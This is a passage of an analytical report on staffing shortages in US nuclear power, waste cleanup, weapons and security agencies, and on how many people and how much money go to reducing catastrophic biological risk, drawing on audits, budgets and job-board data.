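| Security staff | 4,800–5,500 | 5,600–6,500 | 900 | 5% |

Welders, electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople account for half of the growth. Together with operators and technicians, they make up 12,350 of the 19,650 additional workers, more than four times the number of additional engineers. Many of the trade jobs are temporary. Tradespeople make up 50 to 60 per cent of the workforce while a new plant is under construction, but 15 to 20 per cent once it is running. Tradespeople can move in from other industries, though nuclear quality-assurance certification slows this.

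Operators are a smaller group, but the industry can do less to speed up their supply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and their operators, requires operators to train for 18 to 24 months. Vinoski and Hiatt consider this the tightest limit on how fast the industry can grow. Higher pay could attract more trainees, but they would still take up to two years to qualify. Arrow and Capron thought this kind of slow response could prolong a shortage.

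Engineers would be scarcer under more ambitious plans. The country employs about 15,400 nuclear engineers, and only a fifth of them work in power generation. Vinoski and Hiatt estimate that the number would have to roughly double if the country added 200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity.

These employment forecasts do not show how many jobs employers are failing to fill. A survey described in the Department of Energy's *3 Workforce Trends in Nuclear Energy in 2025* (2025) is better evidence of that. In 2024, 63 per cent of manufacturers that supply nuclear power generation found hiring "very difficult", a higher share than in any other kind of electricity generation. More than 80 per cent of employers in nuclear construction, manufacturing, utilities and related services had at least some difficulty hiring.

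The survey asked employers that were already hiring, so its results are stronger evidence of an economic shortage than any forecast for 2050, though they rely on what employers say. Total nuclear energy employment barely changed between 2023 and 2024, at about 68,000, which could mean either that employers were unable to find people or that they had few new jobs to offer. Median pay is high, at $122,610 for reactor operators and $104,240 for technicians, but high pay is weaker evidence of a shortage than rising pay. Many of these jobs do not require an advanced degree.

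Staffing cuts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may also delay new reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, an audit from September 2026, notes that the commission expects many more licence applications for advanced reactors. Yet its budget request for 2027 would pay for 2,606 staff, 7 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. If reviews take longer as a result, companies will need their welders and operators later than the forecasts assume.

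Filling all of these posts would give the country more electricity and help it run reactors safely, but it would do almost nothing to prevent a nuclear war. Plant guards make sabotage harder. A successful attack could contaminate a large area, but a power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon. A larger industry could slightly increase the work of preventing theft and sabotage, because there would be more sites to protect and more nuclear fuel to transport.

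### The cleanup office's 45 per cent vacancy rate

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management oversees the cleanup of waste from decades of nuclear weapons production. Contractors do most of the work, while federal staff manage the contracts and check safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) that the cleanup office had 1,272 federal staff at the end of the 2023 fiscal year, when it said it needed 1,515. Two years later, it had 856 and a vacancy rate of 45 per cent, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026).

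Subtracting the 856 staff from the 1,515 needed leaves a shortfall of 659, or 43.5 per cent. GAO appears instead to have divided vacancies by the total of staff and vacancies. General engineering, for example, had 174 staff and 179 vacancies, and 179 divided by 353 is 51 per cent, the rate GAO reports. For the whole office, a rate of 45 per cent implies about 700 vacancies, which fits the shortfall of "nearly 700" in E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage*. Slow record-keeping may explain the difference of about 40 between 659 and 700. In 2023, staff and vacancies together exceeded the stated need by 20, and officials blamed a delay in recording departures.

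The vacancy rate depends heavily on the staffing target. The need for 1,515 people dates from 2023, and the office has since proposed a staffing level of 950, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026). With 856 staff, the office would be 94 people, or about 10 per cent, short of that level. Adopting the lower target would therefore cut the vacancy rate from 45 per cent to about 10 per cent without hiring anyone. In March 2026 officials told GAO that they did not plan to reduce the office's work to match the lower staffing level.

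Most of the 700 posts are probably unfunded. The 2024 audit describes the 1,515 both as a need and as the total "available" posts, so the office may once have had authority to fill them. But it planned to hire only about 174 people in fiscal 2026, the number its budget supported, including some transfers from elsewhere in the department. Even after those hires, about a third of the posts in the 2023 plan would stay empty. The account that pays for the office's federal staff falls by 5 per cent, from about $313 million to $297 million (Department of Energy, 2026).

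Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, was trying to fill only a small share of its vacant federal posts. It had 209 federal staff and 175 open positions, a vacancy rate of 46 per cent, but aimed to add only 22 people in fiscal 2026, according to Cary in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*. A federal hiring freeze had limited how many posts managers could refill.

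Most of the recent losses were also deliberate and do not show a lack of willing workers. Of the 409 people who left the cleanup office in fiscal 2025, 312 accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. The office did have some trouble hiring before then. GAO's 2024 audit described a slow federal hiring process and difficulty competing with private firms' pay. At the end of fiscal 2023, 27 per cent of general engineering posts were empty, although the office had hired more than 300 people that year.

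Officials told GAO that the office was not hiring at entry level, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear waste oversight at risk as staffing vacancies mount, watchdog warns* (2026). It needs experienced people, and it cannot train them quickly. A new inspector may need a year or more to qualify, and Cary reports that some project directors at Hanford need up to ten years.

GAO's 2024 audit linked understaffing to missed safety inspections, fires and radiation leaks. A department spokesperson told Government Executive that the office still had all the expertise it needed, though its own officials had told GAO that 59 posts especially important for safety were empty. Hanford alone has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. Filling the posts would make the cleanup safer and might help keep some radioactive material from people who would misuse it, though contaminated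 soil can't be made into a nuclear explosive. It would have almost no effect on the risk of nuclear war.

### Unfunded posts at the weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) relies on more than 60,000 contractor employees at its laboratories and plants. About 2,000 federal staff oversee them and manage its weapons and nonproliferation programmes. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) covers most of these federal staff. It describes a 2018 study by NNSA and the government's personnel office that found the agency needed 1,928 people, a fifth more than it had. An internal study in 2020 raised the target to 2,369 by fiscal 2026, 41 per cent more than the agency had at the time.

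NNSA planned to request 2,166 posts for 2026, about 200 fewer than its own estimate of what it needed. The Energy Department later requested only 2,003, in *Federal Salaries and Expenses* (2025), and the next edition shows that the 2026 budget paid for even fewer.

| Staffing level | Full-time equivalents | Below the 2020 target |
|---|---|---|
| Planned request for 2026, as of 2024 | 2,166 | 203 |
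| Actual request for 2026 | 2,003 | 366 |
| Budget for 2026 | 1,846 | 523 |
| Request for 2027 | 1,992 | 377 |
| Plan for 2031 | 2,014 | 355 |

The shortfall of 200 is the difference between the estimated need and the number of posts NNSA planned to request. It therefore counts only posts for which the agency was not seeking funding, so no job seeker could have applied for them. Officials told GAO that the White House and the Energy Department limit what NNSA can request, and that the agency could not hire and train so many people at once. A legal cap on staff numbers, which Congress removed for fiscal 2023, explains only part of the gap, since in 2020 NNSA requested 1,753 posts when the cap was 1,890.

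NNSA also has difficulty filling the posts it can afford and keeping people in them. Officials in more than half of its 23 offices told GAO they struggled to match other employers' pay and benefits or to compete for certain skills. About 1,700 people left between 2013 and 2022, roughly half of them to retire. Voluntary departures overtook retirements in 2019. This is some evidence of an economic shortage, separate from the posts NNSA has not requested.

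There is no reliable estimate of the need for contractors, who make up most of the workforce. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that NNSA had collected its sites' early estimates of the science and engineering workforce they would need over twenty years, but had not finished analysing them. NNSA has promised to finish the analysis by the end of 2027.

In April 2026 NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told lawmakers that the agency planned to hire about 100 federal employees (Salem 2026, *NNSA Williams*). That is less than a fifth of the staffing gap between the 2026 budget and the 2020 target. The 2027 budget request would add 146 posts, 136 of them for nuclear modernisation, the programme to replace or refurbish US warheads and the factories that make their parts.

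In a 2020 internal review, NNSA found that overstretched staff had failed to examine contractors' technical decisions properly on two warhead programmes, which contributed to the failure of an electrical component. More staff might have caught the problem earlier. Whether more staff would also make nuclear war less likely depends on how one thinks the weapons affect that risk.

### Weapons modernisation and the risk of nuclear war

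Supporters of modernisation think that better weapons deter attacks. In testimony to Congress, Williams (2026) argued that the United States faces two near-peer nuclear adversaries for the first time. Williams wants new weapons soon enough to influence those adversaries' decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Supporters reason that a government will not attack if it expects unacceptable retaliation, but might if it doubts that old warheads will work or thinks that the United States has no suitable response to a limited strike. Allies that lose confidence in American protection might also build their own weapons. On this view, an engineer who keeps a warhead programme on schedule makes war slightly less likely.

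Critics can accept that deterrence works and still oppose much of the programme. Submarines already allow the United States to retaliate after a surprise attack, so these critics see little benefit from additional kinds of weapon. They also worry that Russia and China, if they fear losing their missiles in a first strike, may build more of them or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. A leader might also be tempted to use a weapon designed for limited strikes, believing that the war would stay small. If the critics are right, keeping the programme on schedule could increase the danger of nuclear war.

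The disagreement depends partly on whether modernisation replaces ageing weapons or enlarges the arsenal, and the current plans could do both. NNSA is running seven warhead programmes at once. The law requires it to develop the capacity to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads each year, and a House committee has approved a bill that would raise the goal to at least 180 by 2050. Supporters can defend that capacity as a precaution against ageing, but planners in Moscow or Beijing may see it as preparation for a larger arsenal, especially since the New START treaty, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired.

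The other dispute is over how far Russia and China respond to American decisions. If they would expand their arsenals anyway, American restraint would achieve little. If they are reacting to the United States, modernisation helps to cause the threat it is meant to counter. Neither claim has had a clean historical test, so it is uncertain whether a weapons worker raises or lowers the risk of war, even where there is a staffing gap.

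Most of the missing federal staff would have little influence on nuclear weapons policy. A contract manager at a warhead plant can reduce delays and defects, but Congress and the president decide which weapons to build. Posts with more influence, like the one from which Franklin Miller helped to rewrite nuclear targeting guidance, are rare. The effect of safety and security staff is less controversial, because supporters and critics of modernisation both want to prevent accidents and theft.

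### People who secure weapons, materials and power plants

A terrorist group that wanted to build a nuclear bomb would need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are very hard to make, so the group would probably have to steal or buy the material. To prevent this, one NNSA programme removes weapons-usable material from civilian sites or helps those sites stop using it, and another helps protect material abroad and detect smuggling. Filling a post in these programmes would probably do more to reduce the risk of nuclear terrorism than filling one at a power plant or cleanup site.

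These programmes face cuts while spending on weapons grows. NNSA's budget request for 2027 would increase weapons spending by 35 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service, but cut the programme against theft and smuggling abroad by 26 per cent and the programme that removes nuclear material by 19 per cent. NNSA attributes the first cut to money left over from 2026. Spending on nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response, however, would rise by 29 per cent. A House spending bill goes further than the request and cuts the overall nonproliferation account by $282 million, or 12 per cent. Representative Rosa DeLauro argued that this would weaken efforts to secure nuclear material, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear lawmakers protest nonproliferation cuts during bill markup*.

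In October 2026, GAO found that NNSA had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security because of civil service reductions, and that it had lost more staff than it had recently gained through hiring (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). This is the clearest case in the nuclear audits where missing staff could affect a catastrophic risk. Training more specialists would not have prevented it, because the immediate cause was a government decision to reduce its workforce.

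The wider security workforce is an intermediate case because it includes both experts on stolen plutonium and guards at power plants. McAllister (2026) studied this workforce in *Securing the Future*, written for the Stimson Center, a policy research institute in Washington, and funded by NNSA's Office of Radiological Security. McAllister reviewed earlier research, conducted 17 interviews and held a roundtable with 12 participants. Some invitees missed the roundtable because of a federal government shutdown. These methods can reveal why hiring problems occur, but not how common they are.

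The funding matters because NNSA runs some of the programmes that McAllister recommends. McAllister wants reactor developers to use an NNSA security programme, for example, and wants permanent funding for a training scheme for nuclear workers. McAllister also says that the federal staff cuts of 2025 had no lasting effect on NNSA, which rehired about 350 people it had dismissed. But the 2026 budget shows 121 fewer full-time equivalents than in 2025, and GAO's October findings contradict McAllister's claim more directly. However, McAllister reports several facts that weaken the case for a general shortage.

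Most military nuclear security posts are filled. About 6,000 members of the Air Force and 1,000 of the Navy guard nuclear weapons. The Navy had filled 95 per cent of the posts in its whole security branch by January 2026, up from 92 per cent a year before, and Air Force officials estimated a similar level for nuclear security. The Air Force does this by filling nuclear posts first and leaving other security posts short. Recruits need only a high school diploma, so the main difficulty is keeping experienced people. The Air Force promotes people with broad experience, and those who have learned nuclear security often move on before they can train their successors.

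At power plants, turnover has been a bigger problem. In 2022, 15.6 per cent of nuclear security workers left, the highest rate of any staff category McAllister compares. Plants recruit many former soldiers, and better pay in the armed forces and in competing industries has reduced the supply. Roundtable participants also reported more failed background checks, which they linked to drug use.

The evidence for an economic shortage is strongest in cybersecurity. New reactors will rely more on digital controls and perhaps on remote operation, and specialists who can protect these systems are scarce and expensive. But the roundtable participants also said that industry demand for security skills was weak, and they worried that few companies designing advanced reactors had included security specialists in their design teams. Universities and training organisations have considered offering a professional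 certificate in nuclear security for years, but the weak demand has discouraged them. More graduates would not help much until the companies decide to employ them.

The effect of filling a security post depends on what the person protects. Better protection for a warhead or a store of plutonium could prevent a terrorist group from destroying a city, but one more guard adds little where almost every post is full. An experienced officer who stays long enough to train others may add more. NNSA also removes caesium from hospital blood irradiators so that no one can use it in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Such an attack could contaminate part of a city but would kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion. These jobs have little influence on whether governments start a nuclear war, which depends more on the people who work on arms control, nuclear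 policy and crisis decisions.

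## Counts of people and money devoted to worst-case biological risks

Official statistics do not list specialists in engineered pandemics separately, so the available counts come from people in the field, who know it well but also want it to grow.

### The estimate of 160 people

In the first half of 2026, Chris Bakerlee estimated that about 160 people worldwide work full-time on reducing existential biological risk, which Bakerlee treats in practice as the risk that everyone dies. This is narrower than global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), which also includes pandemics that could do lasting damage to civilisation but leave many survivors. Bakerlee is an associate program officer on the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, according to its staff profile *Chris Bakerlee*.

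Bakerlee presented the figure as a rough count. It leaves out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and people whose work helps somewhat but does not aim directly at the problem. It includes everyone at an organisation devoted to existential biological risk, even staff who care more about other benefits of their work. Bakerlee did not publish a list of employers with the estimate, so outsiders cannot check it employer by employer or tell how large the error might be.

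The same figure appears in *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, a 2026 post about a training programme run by Pivotal Research, but this is not independent confirmation because the post credits Bakerlee. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for the field, also lists the fellowship among the grants Bakerlee's team has recommended.

Specialities within the field are tiny. Bakerlee thinks that only about 10 people work full-time on mirror life, such as mirror bacteria. The fellowship post suggests that fewer than 30 may work on "defense-in-depth", which means protecting people after prevention has failed, with respirators, clean indoor air, early detection and fast medical countermeasures. One employer's hiring can noticeably change numbers this small. In July 2026 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports work on the governance of mirror life, was advertising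 two support jobs, and filling both with newcomers would add a fifth to the number Bakerlee estimates.

The total could also go out of date quickly. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the AI team at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on early warning and on the biological risks of AI, tripled its headcount in 2025. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026) reports five more hires at SecureBio in the spring of 2026. Active Site, which studies how AI affects laboratory biology, took on four staff and four interns and fellows. Including the hires that three other organisations announced in July, two issues of the newsletter report 17 new staff, or about a tenth of Bakerlee's total. The field grew by less than that, because some of the recruits already worked in it. One was returning to a former team, and another had helped compile an earlier list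 of biosecurity organisations. The two issues don't report any departures.

A headcount overstates how much trainees add. Pivotal's fellowship lasts nine weeks, so 20 fellows provide a total of about three and a half years of full-time work. Pivotal argues that a cohort of at least 20 could greatly expand the field's capacity, but the larger effect depends on how many fellows find jobs in the field afterwards.

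### The comparison with AI safety

To show how few people work on the problem, Bakerlee compared the 160 with more than 200 organisations working on AI safety. But organisations vary widely in size, so the comparison does not show which field has more workers. Bakerlee also made the count of organisations quickly, by asking the AI model Claude for it and then checking the result with a colleague.

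*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) provides a better comparison. It estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents work on AI safety, seven times Bakerlee's figure for existential biological risk. About 600 do technical research and 500 do other work, such as governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 for 2022, which implies growth of about 40 per cent a year. If that pace continued, AI safety had about 1,400 full-time equivalents by mid-2026, nearly nine times Bakerlee's figure.

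The ratio is still rough. The AI safety count includes organisations that contribute significantly to the field without specialising in it, and Bakerlee's rules would exclude many of their staff. On the other hand, one reader thought the count had missed dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add some.

### How the count changes with the definition

A public map of biosecurity organisations gives some idea of how many people Bakerlee's rules leave out. *Announcing biosecurity.world*, by Pham, Andréoletti and colleagues, reports that the volunteer-compiled map had about 120 entries at launch. If Bakerlee's 160 people all worked at those organisations, each would have an average of 1.3. Yet in late 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the better-known organisations, advertised for a head of its biology programme who would supervise a team of nine. Most of the organisations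 on the map must therefore have few or no staff who meet Bakerlee's definition.

The map can be filtered to show only organisations with a GCBR focus, but deciding which ones qualify takes judgement. The current version of biosecurity.world records these decisions so that people can challenge them. At launch, the compilers warned that the database leaned heavily towards the United States, and to a lesser extent towards Britain and the rest of Europe. Bakerlee's count could have a similar bias, since a funder knows its own applicants and grantees best.

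*Map of the biosecurity landscape*, an older paper by Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, lists seven nonprofits under GCBR-focused technical research. It notes that three work only partly on biosecurity and a fourth also works on AI safety. It adds that universities, and to a lesser extent companies, do most of the relevant technical work. For example, a professor who spends two days a week on far-ultraviolet light that kills airborne viruses might contribute a great deal but would not be counted among the 160.

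The count can include some people and exclude others who do similar work. SecureBio had detected measles in wastewater 21 times by June 2026, and its laboratory staff presumably count towards the 160. A state health department's wastewater epidemiologists do not, although they may find the same outbreak. Jobs at AI companies can also be hard to classify. Google DeepMind was recently looking for someone to lead its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a job that covers all four might not count under Bakerlee's rules.

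| Who counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Full-time on mirror life, worldwide | 10 |
| Full-time on existential biological risk, worldwide | 160 |
| Infectious disease and COVID-19 epidemiologists in US state health departments, 2024 | 3,050 |
| All epidemiologists in US state health departments, 2024 | 5,700 |
| All staff in US state and local health departments | 200,000 |

Counting part-time work could change the total as much as counting more occupations. If 1,000 academics, officials and company scientists each spent a fifth of their time on worst-case pandemics, they would do the work of 200 full-time people, more than Bakerlee counted. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such part-time workers there are.

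### How much money goes to the worst cases

Spending estimates have the same problem with definitions. In early 2024, a contractor for Open Philanthropy spent about 40 hours estimating how much the world spends on biosecurity, defined as preventing disease outbreaks or reducing their effects.

| Annual spending | Estimate | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Health, all funders | $9.8 trillion | |
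| Biosecurity, all funders | $130 billion | 1.3% |
| Biosecurity, philanthropy only | $1 billion | 0.8% |
| GCBR priorities, philanthropy only | about $40 million | 4% |

The philanthropic total combines two calculations. For the first, the contractor searched the web for funders, looked at more than 100 foundations, and guessed low and high figures for each one's yearly spending on biosecurity. The guesses added up to between $780 million and $1.6 billion. Four funders accounted for more than four-fifths of the midpoint: the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccine development. The guess for CEPI ran from $27 million to $327 million, because some of its money comes from the Gates Foundation and might be counted twice.

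The second calculation started with all philanthropic spending on health. Five methods gave an average of $130 billion, coincidentally the same as the figure for all biosecurity spending. The contractor assumed that 1 per cent of this, or $1.3 billion, went to biosecurity. British and American government budgets suggested a share of about 1.5 per cent, which the contractor rounded down because most countries spend less. The contractor then averaged the $1.3 billion with the $780 million to get roughly $1 billion.

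A reader then found a serious mistake in the US figure. The contractor had treated an $88 billion budget request as one year's spending, when it covered five years. Actual US spending in 2023 was about $24 billion. The contractor corrected this in April 2024 and conceded that the $100 billion figure for government spending worldwide was an upper limit and might be at least twice the true amount. If governments spend $50 billion, the total for all funders falls from $130 billion to about $64 billion.

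The correction also weakens the estimate for philanthropy, because the second calculation relied on the 1 per cent share. If the true share is half that, the second calculation gives $650 million, which is below the low end of the first, and the two no longer seem to support each other.

Another reader noticed an error in how the contractor had divided the money among causes. The contractor listed each funder's priorities and assumed it spent equally on all of them, but forgot to divide by the number of priorities. A funder with five priorities therefore counted five times as much as an equally large funder with one. Correcting this reduced the estimate for GCBR priorities from $42 million to $38 million, or from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent of the total. It also moved another of the contractor's estimates further from the outside figure used to check it. A separate source puts philanthropic spending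 on drug-resistant infections at $200–230 million a year. The contractor's estimate fell from about $135 million to $114 million, about half the outside figure, so funders evidently don't divide their money equally.

The contractor's definition of GCBR spending affects the result more than these errors do. It includes all biosecurity spending by four funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It excludes everyone else's. Open Philanthropy provided about $30 million of the total. The 4 per cent is therefore the share these four funders gave. It doesn't measure how much money reduces the risk, and most of the useful money may come from elsewhere, as Gregory Lewis has argued.

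The 4 per cent includes none of CEPI's estimated $177 million, but *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) lists CEPI among organisations working to reduce GCBRs. Counting all of that money would raise the share to about 19 per cent. The category also contains no government money, although the contractor guessed that governments, especially the American one, probably provide most GCBR funding.

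The contractor was about 70 per cent confident that the figures were right to within a factor of two or three, given the chosen definition of biosecurity. Allowing for doubt about the definition widened the margin to a factor of about five. The contractor found very little philanthropic money from outside effective altruism for advanced protective equipment or far-ultraviolet light. That finding is more reliable than the exact percentage, because it would be wrong only if the search had missed a few large grants.

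More recent figures cover only individual funders and budgets. The largest new private commitment is the $500 million fund that Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* announced in 2026. The fund's stated aim is to end illnesses such as colds and flu, though better air filters or broad antiviral drugs could also help against an engineered virus. If Intercept spent the money over ten years and all of it counted, philanthropic spending on GCBR priorities would more than double, but none of it counts under the main-purpose test.

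Government budgets may have moved the other way. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a post on the future of biosecurity, describes cuts proposed in the 2026 US budget, including $361 million from the agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs against biological threats. That is about nine times what the contractor found philanthropists giving to GCBR priorities. Congress does not always accept such proposals, but a cut of that size would outweigh anything the small funders could do in response.

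### Why a small field may still have no shortage

The headcount and spending estimate suggest that worst-case biological risks receive little attention relative to their danger. This matters to someone choosing a career, because in a small field the best projects may still have no one working on them. Bakerlee thinks a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on mirror life policy in their own country within months.

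How neglected a field is also depends on the size of the risk. *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025) puts existential risk at 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology, but argues that some generalists should move from AI safety to biosecurity because biosecurity is more neglected. Using the headcounts above, there are 18 to 27 percentage points of risk per thousand workers for AI and 6 to 19 for biology, so AI safety is, if anything, more neglected. The advice therefore depends more on Ajeya's further claim that biosecurity has plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the risk.

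Even a badly neglected field may have no jobs to offer. A headcount of 160 is consistent with three different shortages. Employers might have money for 40 more people but be unable to find them, in which case more applicants would help. There might be 500 qualified applicants and no money to pay them, in which case more funding would help. Or money and applicants might both be plentiful while experienced staff have no time to train anyone, in which case more managers would help. If 20 of the 160 could each supervise two newcomers a year, the field could absorb only 40 a year, however many it needed.

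Growth also does not show whether a field is short of workers. AI safety has nearly tripled in size since 2022 and still has more junior applicants than junior posts. A field can grow quickly because funders provide more money, while the number of people who want to join grows even faster.

When Open Philanthropy was hiring for several teams at once, someone asked whether the numbers of open positions meant that biosecurity was shorter of talent than AI safety. Bakerlee, writing as cwbakerlee, said no and explained that the numbers reflected each team's needs at the time.

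## Job postings and accounts of hiring in catastrophic biosecurity

Funders and recruiters for work on worst-case pandemics still say the field needs more people, but some young people who have tried to join it have found very few jobs they could get. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the recruiters mostly want people who can run a project, while most of the disappointed applicants are looking for a first job.

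### What funders and field-builders say they need

In *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, sharmaayushmaan (2026), who works with student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism but wrote in a personal capacity, says that the primary constraint on biosecurity is people. The post is aimed mainly at people who will start organisations and take charge of neglected problems.

Bakerlee, the source of the 160-person estimate, makes a similar case in a list of ten projects that need someone to lead them. One is to get three countries, with at least 500 million people between them, to stockpile enough respirators for all their critical workers by the end of 2027. Another is to set up a permanent team that tests whether DNA suppliers and AI companies can keep dangerous materials and information from attackers. The tenth is to find leaders for the other nine and for similar projects, and Bakerlee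 wants every project to have a capable leader by the end of 2026. Bakerlee thinks judgement, commitment and the ability to get things done are scarcer than technical credentials, and that a lack of credentials rarely holds this work back.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Bakerlee's team, gave 80,000 Hours staffing figures in an interview recorded in August 2025. The respirator project had about three full-time staff and an interim chief executive, and was looking for a permanent one. An early detection project had 10 to 12 people. Nobody worked full-time on improvised air filters or on how to supply and distribute glycol vapour, which kills germs in indoor air. Snyder-Beattie says that often only one person could do a particular job, though candidates often assume that someone else would take it if they refused. In those cases, nearly all the value of the work depends on the recruit taking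 the job, but the claim is about candidates whom a funder has picked out for demanding roles.

Half of Snyder-Beattie's team have no background in biology. Snyder-Beattie studied economics. One of the people Snyder-Beattie considers most effective was a software engineer at Amazon and then ran a startup. The respirator project's interim head trained as a mechanical engineer and had briefly run METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, writes in the summary that readers don't need a biology PhD. These examples support that advice, but the engineer and the interim head both had substantial experience of other kinds, so the examples don't show that someone can join with no experience.

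Bakerlee and Snyder-Beattie help decide which projects get money, so they are well placed to know which ones have stalled for lack of a leader. But they lose little if too many people apply, while applicants may spend years preparing for jobs that don't exist. Snyder-Beattie answered "Possibly" when Wiblin asked whether Snyder-Beattie might be biased towards wanting people to enter biosecurity.

### A student's objection

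A student who had been looking for a first job in biosecurity wrote an essay asking the field to be honest with young people. It describes three steps into the field: taking an introductory course, trying a short research project or fellowship, and then looking for a full-time job. The first two steps have become easy, but the third is much harder than the advice to students suggests.

The essay attributes this to the small size of the employers. A small nonprofit with urgent work has little time to train anyone, so it prefers people who can contribute immediately. A former congressional aide already knows how Congress works, and a microbiologist with a PhD already understands the science behind a policy, so redirecting either of them towards pandemics is quicker than training a 22-year-old. The student writes that young people go from one research assistant job to the next without finding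 a post where they can use what they have learned.

Advisers had also told the student that law school, medical school or a PhD would take too long, yet many people in senior policy jobs were lawyers and doctors who had changed careers. The essay argues that advisers should say plainly when a job requires five years of doctoral study, three years in Congress or a decade of engineering. It acknowledges that a few unusually capable people may find a faster route.

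One person who replied disagreed with the charge of dishonesty and saw few organisations pushing people into biosecurity. They suggested that most readers of the forum could already contribute with enough motivation and persistence. But they also recommended concentrating resources on PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and others with experience, which is close to what the student was complaining about.

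Another respondent said that requirements vary by job. Developing technical standards for screening DNA orders takes different skills from campaigning for a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The respondent thought many of the best opportunities were in policy, but said that work depends heavily on personal connections. Capable researchers from poorer countries are at a particular disadvantage there. An expert on the technical side, whom Franz and Alexanian interviewed for an earlier series of anonymous answers, thought capable young people would probably find better mentors and career paths in policy than in technical work.

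### The job board's count

80,000 Hours replied to the essay with figures from its job board, where it had sorted the biosecurity postings for 2025 by the experience employers asked for.

| Experience level | Postings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 | 11% |
| Entry-level or junior | 12 | 4% |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 | 24% |
| Junior or mid-level | 31 | 11% |
| Mid-level (5–9 years) | 73 | 25% |
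| Mid-level or senior | 20 | 7% |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 | 14% |
| Several levels | 10 | 3% |
| Total | 287 | |

Half of the postings, 144 of 287, were open to people with less than five years' experience, and 133, or 46 per cent, asked for at least five years. 80,000 Hours concluded that junior people face a scarcity of openings, but not because employers prefer experience. The table supports this as far as the advertised requirements go, although only 44 postings, or 15 per cent, were clearly open to people with no experience.

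The student replied that many of those listings were part-time projects, trial placements, forms for expressing interest, or full-time jobs tagged as junior that also admitted senior candidates or required a master's degree or PhD. The student thought anyone going through the entry-level listings that day would struggle to find more than five to ten jobs that a young person without a PhD could compete for.

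That estimate is compatible with the job board's count. If each advertisement stays up for six to eight weeks, only five to seven of the year's 44 postings are on the board at any one time. A graduate who checks the board in a given month can therefore find few openings, even if the year's total looks respectable, and has to compete for them with everyone else looking that month.

An advertised requirement is also only a minimum. Another commenter suggested checking whether the people hired had more experience than the advertisement asked for. If 50 people apply for a post that requires one year of experience, the employer may well choose someone with six. The job board does not record who got the jobs, so its figures cannot establish whether employers select for experience.

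The total of 287 postings is hard to reconcile with a specialist field of about 160 full-time workers. It would mean almost two advertised jobs for every person in the field, or nearly three using Snyder-Beattie's August 2025 figure of fewer than 100 people. The field is growing fast, but not fast enough to explain those ratios. The job board's category covers both biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, so many of the postings were probably for work on natural outbreaks or general health policy. 80,000 Hours also warned that the board misses some jobs and that the organization's own values affect which ones it lists.

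The number of specialist openings for beginners is therefore probably far below 44. Suppose employers that focus on the worst cases advertised 60 jobs in a year, which would be a lot for a field of 160. If 15 per cent of those were open to people with no experience, as on the job board, beginners could apply for nine. A single university with an active biosecurity group could produce that many applicants.

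### Vacancies and recent hires

The July 2026 issue of GCBR Organization Updates is a better guide to specialist jobs, because its editors collect news from organisations they think reduce catastrophic biological risks. It lists 15 kinds of job at ten employers and an open call for contractors. Six of the 15 have "lead", "senior", "chief" or "staff" (a senior research grade) in the title. Three are support posts: an operations coordinator, an executive director's associate and an executive assistant. The rest include engineers, researchers and programme officers, and none is labelled junior or entry-level. Support posts may be the easiest way into the field for someone with little experience, although a chief executive's assistant often needs several years of it.

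A month earlier, Tessa and Anemone had listed three open jobs: a chief of staff, a partnership lead and a senior manager for work with defence organisations. Active Site was also planning to recruit two scientists and two leads.

In July, three organisations announced the arrival of eight people, all with "senior", "director", "chief" or "lead" in their titles. Two were senior programme associates at Coefficient Giving, a grade that may require only a few years' experience, but none of the eight was obviously a beginner. Active Site, by contrast, recently took on three associate scientists as well as interns and fellows. Laboratories may have more junior work to offer than small policy teams because they need people to carry out experiments.

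SecureBio's hiring shows how much the demand for workers can depend on grants. Many software engineers had asked Jeff Kaufman, who leads its detection team, about working there. In *Software Engineering at SecureBio* (2025), Kaufman recalls telling people who seemed very good that there was no opening, and that any future opening depended on funding and strategy. By October 2025 SecureBio had two openings for software engineers, neither of which required a background in biology. Kaufman was looking for more engineers in June 2026, when the team expected its weekly volume of genetic data to more than double within a year (*SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers*, 2026).

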